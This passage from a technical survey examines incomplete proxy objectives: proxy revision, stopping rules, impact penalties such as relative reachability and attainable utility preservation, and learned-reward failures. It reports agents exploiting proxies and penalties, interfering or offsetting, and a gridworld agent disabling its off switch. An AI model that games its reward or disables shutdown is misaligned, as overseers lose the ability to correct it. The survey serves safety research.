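At (4.12, 4.12, 7, 4.12), revenue, engagement quality and well-being each have a sensitivity of 0.121. Diversity has a sensitivity of only 0.071, so it still has more attention than it should. The principal would like to move attention from diversity to the other three, but a proxy that includes only two attributes must leave out one of those three, and the agent may take attention from that one instead. The guarantee therefore ends at 19.37.

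True utility would still go on rising for a while under A + B if the agent now began to draw equally on diversity and well-being, but the principal can't count on that.

In both runs the principal sends the same proxy until the end, so only the last intervention, switching off, is useful. Other efficient agents make the principal change the proxy. Suppose the agent raises only revenue, and does so by lowering only well-being. At (5, 1, 7, 5) revenue ties with well-being, and the principal replaces A + B with B alone. If the agent then raises engagement quality by lowering revenue, these two meet at 3.61, with true utility at 19.21. The principal returns to A + B, and even if the agent lowers only well-being from then on, the run ends with true utility at 19.37 again. From this start, no efficient agent can make the guarantee end at a lower true utility, because it ends only when the three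 smallest attributes are equal, and the fourth can't be above 7.

A third place in the proxy removes the stall. At (4.12, 4.12, 7, 4.12) the principal would send A + B + D, the agent could draw only on diversity, and the run would finish at 20. (Keeping the unmentioned attributes fixed between revisions also removes it, by Proposition 5.)

The stall can come much sooner than it does here. If the platform starts at (1, 1, 1, 9.85), true utility is 12.85 and could rise by 7.15. But three attributes are already tied at 1, so a principal with a two-attribute proxy has no guarantee of any gain. An agent with the proxy A + B could begin by using up the remaining diversity. With thousands of attributes, many of them about equally neglected, a proxy that covers only a few may often leave the principal without a guarantee of improvement.

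### How fast the agent may change the world

Theorem 3 guarantees that a safe neighbourhood exists but doesn't give its size. Proposition 4 uses that neighbourhood to limit the agent's speed. If the speed ‖f‖ stays below v, the agent moves less than vδ in the time δ between checks. The principal gains in that interval as long as the ball of radius vδ around the current state lies inside the safe neighbourhood.

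The size of the neighbourhood is easy to calculate in the recommender while A and B are equal and the whole budget is in use. Suppose the agent raises only revenue and takes resources only from well-being. True utility stays above its level at the last check until the two attributes have swapped values, when it returns to that level. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), the swap ends at (7, 1, 7, 1), a distance of 6√2, or about 8.49. Every other efficient route stays safe for at least that distance. The safe radius is therefore √2 times the gap between the mentioned attributes and the smaller of the two unmentioned ones, and it shrinks to zero as that gap closes.

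With a fixed δ, the guarantee therefore stops holding before the sensitivities become equal. The next table shows true utility at the point where the gap between them becomes too small for the guarantee.

| Furthest the agent can move between checks | Smallest safe gap | True utility if it draws on C and D equally | True utility if it draws on D only |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | almost 0 | 20 | 19.37 |
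| 1 | 0.71 | 19.95 | 19.33 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 19.18 | 18.70 |
| 8 | 5.66 | 16.49 | 16.43 |

If the agent can move more than 8.49 between checks, the principal has no guarantee even at the start. But moderately frequent checks have little downside here. The principal could also shorten the interval or slow the agent down as the gap closes, although the model keeps δ fixed.

Flo, who summarised the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, found it interesting that the frequency of updates matters even when the agent can reverse its changes. In the recommender example, every change to the ranking is reversible, since attention taken from well-being can go back to it. Suppose the checks are so far apart that the agent finishes optimising each proxy before the next check. Under A + B it reaches (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The principal sees that diversity and well-being have fallen to zero and changes the proxy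 to C + D, and by the next check the platform is at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07). True utility is 14.14 at every check, however many revisions the principal makes, although the agent may pass through the optimum each time it moves between the two extremes.

Revision thus limits how fast the agent may go instead of how far. The limited agent that Marklund and colleagues describe is penalised for its total departure from harmless behaviour, but under Proposition 4 the agent may go any distance, as long as the principal can check it often enough.

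A speed limit only makes sense if the world changes gradually. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives an example where it doesn't. An agent controls two railway switches, and two trains are approaching the junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, because they then collide. The agent assigns the same values except that it values the collision at 1. Because the other three settings are harmless, the agent can't take a small step towards the collision that would warn the principal.

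The paper recommends designs that limit optimisation pressure directly, such as *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. This requires no monitoring, but it works only if few high-scoring actions are disastrous. At the junction, a quantilizer choosing from the top half of the settings would still cause a collision half the time.

### Stopping when things get worse

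The rule in Theorem 3 requires the principal to know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state the agent reaches. Neth proposes a less demanding alternative called *chill optimization*. The principal builds the best proxy they can and lets the agent optimise it. When true utility starts to fall, the principal stops the agent, looks for a better proxy and starts again. The principal needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much or why.

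In the two main recommender runs, stopping at the first decline in true utility does as well as the rule based on sensitivities. True utility peaks at 20 when the agent draws equally on diversity and well-being and at 19.37 when it draws only on well-being, so a principal who notices the first decline stops at the same points as the rule. But without sensitivities, the principal has no assurance about the next step. They might start with C + D, and true utility would fall at once. Neth accepts that the strategy guarantees neither an optimum nor any improvement on the starting state. It also includes no method for finding the better proxy that is supposed to follow each stop.

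It can be hard to tell even whether true utility is rising or falling, because it may depend on things nobody can measure and the effects of optimisation may arrive late. Suppose the principal sees revenue and engagement quality immediately, but sees diversity and well-being as they were when A and B were each one unit lower. On the route that draws on C and D equally, true utility appears to peak when A and B reach 6, where it is actually 19.48. If the delay is two units, the principal stops at 7, where true utility is 16 and the whole gain is lost.

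Neth also points out that true utility can fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a natural disaster or a hostile third party. The principal might then stop a useful agent even though optimizing the proxy still does good. Improvements from elsewhere could also hide the harm an agent is doing. Neth finds the strategy plausible for public policy, though a failing policy may continue for legal or institutional reasons. For an AI system, the strategy also depends on the system letting people switch it off.

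### Stopping before things can get worse

Another approach is to stop optimizing the proxy as soon as the next step might lower true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive such a rule for agents that learn by trial and error in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. To use it, the principal doesn't have to observe true reward but does need an upper limit on how wrong the proxy is.

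The rule is based on a geometric picture. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions, and one can describe it by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so one can draw each reward function as an arrow, and optimisation as movement in the arrow's direction inside a flat-sided region of possible frequencies. The angle between two arrows measures how much the reward functions disagree, and at 0 degrees they rank all policies the same way.

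If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from the interior of the region raises both. Eventually the agent reaches a side of the region and has to slide along it. This turns the agent away from the proxy's direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each additional side the agent meets adds to this risk.

Suppose the principal is confident that the angle is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the agent should stop at the first step i for which

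[G(πᵢ₊₁) − G(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R̂‖.

G(πᵢ) is the expected proxy reward of the policy at step i, ηᵢ is its list of frequencies, and ‖R̂‖ is the length of the proxy's arrow, measured within the directions in which policies can vary. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, which shrinks as the agent's direction turns away from the arrow. Once the inequality holds, the next step would lower the expected reward under at least one of the reward functions that could still be the true one. If the gain per unit of movement only decreases during the optimisation, stopping at this point also gives the best worst-case result.

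The same calculation works for the recommender because its true utility and its proxy are both linear. The angle between A + B and A + B + C + D is 45 degrees, and the steepest route reduces diversity and well-being equally. With θ set to 45 degrees, the rule stops the agent at (5, 5, 5, 5). The agent stops too soon if θ is 60 degrees and too late if it is 30, with a true utility of 19.32 in both cases. At 5 degrees, it continues until true utility falls to 15.32, which is lower than at the start. If θ is above about 82 degrees, the agent never starts optimizing the proxy.

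Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, random networks of states and a path beside a cliff. They built each proxy by blending the true reward with a second random reward, so the errors weren't omissions. Overoptimisation occurred in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 experiments without the rule, and never with it. But with the rule, the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10 per cent in the random networks to about 44 per cent beside the cliff. Half of the runs in the random networks lost almost nothing.

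Such losses are unsurprising, because in about four-fifths of the original experiments more optimisation did no harm, so stopping early could only reduce reward. The rule guards against a fall in reward under any reward function within θ of the proxy, and most of these would have gone on rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule where avoiding overoptimisation is essential. It also takes a lot of computation in large environments, because it requires the frequencies for each successive policy.

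They also sketch a way to combine stopping with revision. When the stopping rule is met, the principal consults a costly source of information about the true reward, such as expert judgement, and gets a better proxy with a smaller θ, with which the agent continues. If θ shrinks towards 0 over repeated consultations, the procedure reaches the best policy for the true reward after finitely many of them. The principal revises the proxy when its remaining error begins to matter rather than at fixed intervals.

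But the procedure assumes that the proxy can become as accurate as one likes, which an incomplete proxy can't. In the recommender, no linear proxy with two attributes comes closer than 45 degrees to true utility, and none with three comes closer than 30. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal gets a proxy that suits the current state better but is never more complete.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post that introduced the paper, which shares the title *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objects to the bound on the angle itself. The commenter argues that if a proxy is close to the true objective everywhere, optimising it gives a nearly optimal result. The classic failures happen, in this view, because a roughly right proxy becomes useless in new conditions. The commenter's example is a British reward for dead snakes, which led people to farm snakes.

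This doesn't refute the theorem, because the angle is defined over every policy the agent could adopt, including snake farming. But it does make θ hard to estimate. Before anyone had thought of farming snakes, officials who compared the number of dead snakes with the number at large would have judged the proxy excellent and set θ far too low. As Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge, a θ that is too low can allow as much overoptimisation as having no stopping rule.

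## When does it help to let the objective refer to the full state?

Revising the reward function leaves the agent free to take resources from whatever the current proxy omits. In its strictest form, an objective that refers to the full state removes that freedom by holding the omitted attributes fixed. This prevents any loss from omission, but it also blocks every improvement that requires an omitted attribute to change.

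### Freezing the unmentioned attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add one requirement to their model, which is that sₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ = sₖ⁽⁰⁾ for every unmentioned attribute k at every time t. The principal may mention any attributes, as long as there is at least one. The proxy is the same as in Theorem 3:

Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾).

By Proposition 2, the proxy Ũ(s_J) equals the true utility U(s) in every state the agent may visit. The unmentioned attributes keep their initial values in these states, so U(s) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾), which is the proxy. Every gain on the proxy is therefore an equal gain in true utility, and overoptimisation can't occur.

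The proposition rules out a loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. At (1, 1, 7, 7) in the recommender, diversity (C) and well-being (D) use 98 of the 100 units of attention. If the agent must keep both at 7, then A² + B² can be at most 2. A + B is then also at most 2, which the platform already has, so the agent can't increase the proxy of revenue plus engagement quality.

With the proxy A + C, the agent keeps B at 1 and D at 7, which leaves A² + C² ≤ 50. The best choice is A = C = 5, which raises true utility from 16 to 18. The other proxies that pair a neglected attribute with an abundant one also raise it to 18, while the proxy C + D doesn't raise it at all.

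Freezing therefore changes which attributes the principal should mention. Under Theorem 3, the principal mentions only the most sensitive ones. But resources can't be taken from a frozen attribute, so the proxy must also include an attribute that should shrink. This is awkward for the designers in the example, who chose revenue and engagement quality because they were the easiest to measure.

The freeze does better when some resources are idle. From (3, 3, 3, 3), an agent with the proxy A + B can use the spare attention to reach about (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), where true utility is 18.81. Without the freeze, true utility would have ended at 14.14.

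### Combining the freeze with revision

Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each check, the principal sends a proxy that contains the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent holds the rest fixed until the next check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the state converges to an optimum. In the recommender, two proxies are enough:

| Proxy | State the agent reaches | True utility |
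|---|---|---|
| (start) | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| A + C | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 |
| B + D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The combination also works from (1, 1, 1, 9.85), where revision alone offered no guarantee because three attributes tie. Optimizing the proxies A + D, A + B and C + D in turn raises true utility from 12.85 to 16, then 18, then 20.

The proof has four steps.

1. By Proposition 2, gains on each proxy are gains in true utility. Utility has a maximum among feasible states, so it must converge.
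2. In the limiting state s*, all sensitivities are equal and no resources are idle. Otherwise a proxy with two suitable attributes would raise utility above its supposed limit.
3. Let α be the common sensitivity, so that ∂U/∂sᵢ = α · ∂C/∂sᵢ at s*. Because C(s) is convex, any other feasible state s′ satisfies Σᵢ (s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) · ∂C/∂sᵢ ≤ C(s′) − C(s*) ≤ 0.
4. Because U is concave, U(s′) − U(s*) ≤ Σᵢ (s′ᵢ − s*ᵢ) · ∂U/∂sᵢ. The right side is α times the sum in step 3, so it is at most 0, and no feasible state is better than s*.

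The agent can't overshoot, so the principal can let it finish optimizing each proxy before sending the next. Without the freeze, letting it finish left the platform swinging between two extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the result needs the assumptions of both remedies, though their proof doesn't appear to use the assumption that the agent is efficient.

Step 2 doesn't account for the attributes' floors. If diversity can't fall below 6, the two proxies lead to (3.74, 5, 6, 5), where true utility is 19.74. Revenue is now the most sensitive attribute and diversity the least, but diversity can't shrink, so the rule can't make further progress and utility stays just below the best feasible value, 19.86. The principal could fix this by ignoring attributes that have reached their floors. The number of revisions is a larger practical problem. Each revision changes only two attributes, so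 if a thousand attributes start at the wrong level, the principal needs at least 500 revisions.

### From a freeze to a penalty

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect the freeze to be hard to implement, because the agent would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A strict ban on change can also make a task impossible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. Under a rule against irreversible changes, the agent could never break an egg, whatever the reward.

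Practical methods therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, write the total reward at time t as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, s′ is a *baseline* state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β weights the penalty.

To see what the weight β does in the recommender example, suppose the agent can observe diversity and well-being and maximises A + B − β(|C − 7| + |D − 7|).

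| Weight β | State the agent reaches | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 |
| 1/7 | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 16 |
| 1/2 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 18.97 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 2 | (3.16, 3.16, 6.32, 6.32) | 18.97 |
| 7 or more | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |

A penalty weight of 7 or more has the same effect as a freeze. At a weight of 1, losing a unit of well-being lowers the agent's reward by exactly as much as it lowers the principal's utility, so the agent stops at the optimum. In this example, the principal gains at any weight between one-seventh and 7. But the penalty's formula names diversity and well-being, the attributes the original objective doesn't mention, so a principal who had forgotten them couldn't write it. The methods that researchers have tested use broader measures of change.

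### Measuring change without listing what matters

A simple measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But once the agent has done one irreversible thing, this penalty is already at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, *relative reachability*, counts how many options the agent has closed off. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, defined as the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. The penalty is

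d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

the average loss of reachability over all states s in the set S. Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a second one removes more states. Nobody has to tell the agent that vases matter. On the other hand, the formula counts a state nobody cares about as much as one that everybody does. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would again require information about the principal's values.

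*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total discounted reward it could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

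R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. The denominator puts the penalty on a standard scale, and λ is the penalty's weight.

Their argument for this penalty depends on treating reward design as a repeated game in which designers observe mistakes and correct the reward function. A correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably also stay able to pursue the right one once the designers have specified it. Letting the objective refer to the full state helps here because it keeps the world in a condition where the next revision can still work.

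The absolute value in the formula means that the agent is penalized for gaining ability to pursue goals as well as for losing it, even though gaining it seems harmless when the goals are good. Turner and colleagues include it because of the off switch. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. Disabling the switch would increase its ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty that covered only decreases would not apply.

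A third method rewards the agent for leaving future tasks possible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine that after the current task the agent will receive another one in the same environment, with a goal state drawn at random. The extra reward in state s_T is

β · D(s_T) · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s_T)],

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s_T) is the number of steps needed to reach its goal, and γ is a discount factor below 1. D equals 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. In a second version, the exponent is the larger of Nᵢ(s_T) and Nᵢ(s′_T), where s′_T is the baseline state. The agent then gets no credit for making a goal easier to reach than it would have been by default. In a deterministic environment, this version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

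### Choosing the baseline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's freeze compares the present state with the starting state, which causes no problems in their model because only the agent changes anything. But in a world that also changes on its own, each of the usual baselines can lead to bad behaviour.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that would have happened anyway |
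| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the benefits of its own task |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent ignores harm that is already on its way |

The first failure is called *interference*. In one of the DeepMind gridworlds (small worlds made of squares), a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry diner. Once the diner eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with the starting-state baseline takes the plate off the belt.

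The inaction baseline removes this incentive but creates another, called *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is moving towards the end of a belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and keeps adding to the penalty. To stop the penalty from growing, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

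The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because it penalizes each action only once. But if the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will already be falling when the next comparison begins, so the baseline will include the breakage. To catch such delayed effects, the agent can use a model to predict what would happen if it did nothing from now on, with and without its latest action.

This repair is incomplete. In an example from the 2020 paper, the agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, although they had favoured the stepwise one in 2018. They would use the task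 reward to prevent offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact instead of once for rescuing it. The stepwise baseline remains in use, for instance in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

Doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for an agent driving along a winding road, which would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that the agent might conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

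Chance events cause further trouble. The 2020 paper describes a visitor who knocks over a vase on 10 per cent of visits. The agent should not interfere on those visits and should avoid breaking the vase on the others, so it needs to know what would have happened this time without it. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

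All these baselines also classify changes by their cause, not by their value to the principal. If a fire had started without the agent, the penalty under an inaction baseline would give the agent no incentive to put it out. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that work on side effects uses a baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge performance. A low penalty is therefore evidence that the agent changed little, which is good for the principal only if the default was good.

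### Experiments in gridworlds

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties with different baselines and measures of change in several gridworlds. They trained simple agents for 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds, and scored them from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. In two of these worlds, badly designed penalties caused the unwanted behaviour. On the sushi belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0. With the vase on the belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but one using discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0.

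The penalty was necessary in a third world, where the shortest route to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner. An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did one penalised for being unable to return to the baseline. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. Both measures also did well in all three worlds when combined with the stepwise baseline.

These scores are somewhat inflated. For each penalty in each world, the experimenters picked the weight β that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which a principal with an incomplete objective can't do.

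Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds in 2019. A standard agent failed three, wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off switch. AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five. Versions with another baseline, or with a penalty only for decreases, each failed at least one. The successful agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, and a version without a model failed the off-switch test. In the crate world, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an action that makes one goal harder for the agent to achieve tends to make many others harder too.

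In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues set the weight more realistically, choosing the largest one that still let the agent complete its task. Rewarding the agent only for keeping the starting state reachable prevented side effects in one of four test worlds, because the other three required irreversible actions. The future-tasks reward prevented side effects wherever the experimenters could compute it exactly, but without a baseline the agent took the sushi in every episode. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, which had three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation left about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

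### A larger test in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built the game SafeLife at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, as a harder test. The game uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are often fragile. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent. The agent never sees this score, and Wainwright and Eckersley warn that training on it would defeat the purpose of the test.

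Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, mostly for five million steps each. They used only one auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network trained to compress each view of the game into a single number. They compared AUP with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, and with one penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value.

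| Task | AUP's reward relative to no penalty | AUP's side effects relative to no penalty | Penalty on any change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 27.8% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
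| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The penalty on any change is the closest of these methods to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's freeze. It protected the green cells well on the three boards that changed little by themselves, where change from the starting state is almost the same as the side-effect score. On the fourth board, cells changed whatever the agent did, and the agent wandered erratically. AUP protected the green cells less well on two of the first three boards but still worked on the fourth.

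AUP's success depended on its settings. At higher values of λ the agent stopped moving, and four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than one, which surprised the experimenters. They also tested the agents on their training levels. Even so, AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks without any information about green cells.

### Work since 2025

Recent research has adapted these penalties more than it has tested them at scale. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This helps to choose the weight, although someone or something presumably still has to recognise undesirable outcomes. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference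 action. In medicine, for example, one might compare surgery with a less invasive treatment.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AUP-style limit on side effects fourth among five objectives, below deference to people, access to the off switch and truthfulness, and above the task itself. According to the paper, a version of AUP works for language models in chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

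*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly measured unwanted changes by language-model agents during evaluation instead of training the agents to avoid them. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether an agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that its task never mentions. A benchmark like this can reveal a problem but doesn't provide a penalty that would fix it. The evidence that impact penalties work still comes mainly from gridworlds and SafeLife.

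### What the remedy requires

The agent must be able to detect changes in the unmentioned attributes. If the recommender can detect changes in diversity but not in well-being, it will keep diversity at 7 and let well-being fall to 0. True utility ends at 17.10, above its starting value, but only because well-being can't fall below 0. Broad measures such as AUP can miss effects too, since Turner and colleagues note that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values.

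The starting state, or whatever default the baseline represents, must also be worth preserving. In the recommender example, diversity and well-being start high. If the designers instead added the penalty after years of pursuing revenue, with the platform at (7, 7, 1, 1), a freeze would preserve the damage, and a penalty on any change would discourage the agent from repairing it.

Finally, the task must be achievable without much change to the unmentioned attributes. The freeze raised true utility from 12 to 18.81 when the platform had attention to spare, but did not raise it when the platform had none. A moderate penalty can allow some necessary changes, as it does for the omelette, but only if its weight is roughly right. If a platform already uses all of its users' attention, it can raise revenue only by reducing something else, and under a freeze the designers have to specify what.

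## When do more inputs make a reward function worse?

An objective can refer to the full state in three ways. It can constrain every attribute, as the freeze does and as impact penalties do more loosely. It can be a reward function that takes every attribute as an input, or it can come from the judgements of someone who sees every attribute. A constraint needs no weights because it counts any change as bad, but a reward function needs one for every input, and whoever sets them can get them wrong.

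In the recommender example, each attribute added to the proxy raised the final true utility, but only because the principal weighed all of them correctly. Suppose the reward covers all four attributes with the right weights and also counts the notifications the platform sends (N), which nobody values. In past data notifications went along with revenue, so the reward gives each one a weight of 0.1. Notifications use little attention:

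A² + B² + C² + D² + (N/100)² ≤ 100.

The agent sends about 980 notifications, and true utility ends at 3.92, compared with 14.14 under the two-attribute proxy A + B. If notifications used attention at the same rate as revenue, the same false weight would barely reduce true utility, which would end at 19.98. A small false weight does great harm when the agent can increase the feature a lot using few resources.

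### Features that only accompany success

Tien, He and colleagues found this kind of failure in simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used three main tasks, each with a known true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the second task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

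The experimenters produced attempts of varying quality by making a well-trained agent act at random some of the time, and they used the true reward to decide which of two attempts was better. They then trained a neural network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The network's inputs included everything the true reward depends on. Finally, they trained new agents on the learned reward.

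| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success of agents trained on it | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than agents trained on the true reward did, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures. More data helped only with feeding, where success rose from 5.7 to 43.7 to 60.3 per cent as the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326. Success at Reacher never got above 10 per cent, and success at scratching hardly changed.

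In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied. The learned reward also had the angles and speeds of the joints as inputs. Fast movement was slightly more common in good states, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. The agent then folded its arm and spun, much faster than in the attempts used to train the reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically, and the more of these inputs they kept, the worse the agent performed.

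Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was relevant. The network received the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. Almost every attempt in the data approached from the front, where moving the spoon towards the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

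The usual checks did little to predict these failures. Some reward models with over 99 per cent accuracy still produced bad agents. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on its training data but less closely in the states the agents later visited. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse, because the agents exploited the penalty as well.

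The experiments used small networks and preferences generated by a formula instead of people, and each main result averages three training runs. In a fourth environment, where a simulated animal has to run and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right once it had enough data. So we can't infer from these experiments how often the large reward models used for language go wrong like this. But the experiments do show that clean labels, plenty of data and complete inputs together don't guarantee a correct reward function.

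A correct reward doesn't fully remove the problem either. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent could learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin. In that case the confusion is in the agent's behaviour, and changing the reward function's inputs wouldn't necessarily fix it.

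### When the missing input is the one that matters

Removing inputs can also make a reward function worse. In another feeding experiment, agents trained with a learned reward succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, the success rate fell to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

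An agent that was trained on the true reward and also couldn't observe the food still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. So the missing information was essential for learning what to reward, even though the robot could do the task without it.

A reward function can also fail because its inputs contain the necessary information in a form the network doesn't learn to use. The itch-scratching reward received the tool's position, its previous position and the force it applied, which together determine whether a scratch has happened, but the network still didn't learn to reward scratching. It did far better once the experimenters added a single input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. A principal therefore has to decide how to describe the state, as well as how much of it to include.

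One solution is to start with a short list of features and add to it when it fails. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that adjusts its reward whenever a person physically corrects it. Suppose the robot's reward covers only the distance from its hand to the table, and a person keeps pushing the arm away from a laptop. No weight on the distance to the table explains those pushes, so the list is missing a feature.

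The robot then asks the person to guide its arm from places where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to places where it is weak. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer account of the method, calls these movements *feature traces*. The feature's value only decreases along each trace, which gives the robot enough information to learn the feature from raw measurements and then find a weight for it.

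In tests with a real robot arm and with users of a simulated one, the method needed less data than learning the whole reward from demonstrations, and the resulting reward generalised better. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes a later method that uses a language model to supply features.

This is interactive revision, but each correction can permanently add an attribute, which no revision in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does. It also helps when the principal has forgotten an attribute and so doesn't know to check it, because people can push a robot away from a laptop without having thought to list laptops. But it works only when the person notices the harm and is close enough to intervene.

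### Tasks that no reward over the state can express

A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them, even with every input and unlimited data. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for each of three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions.

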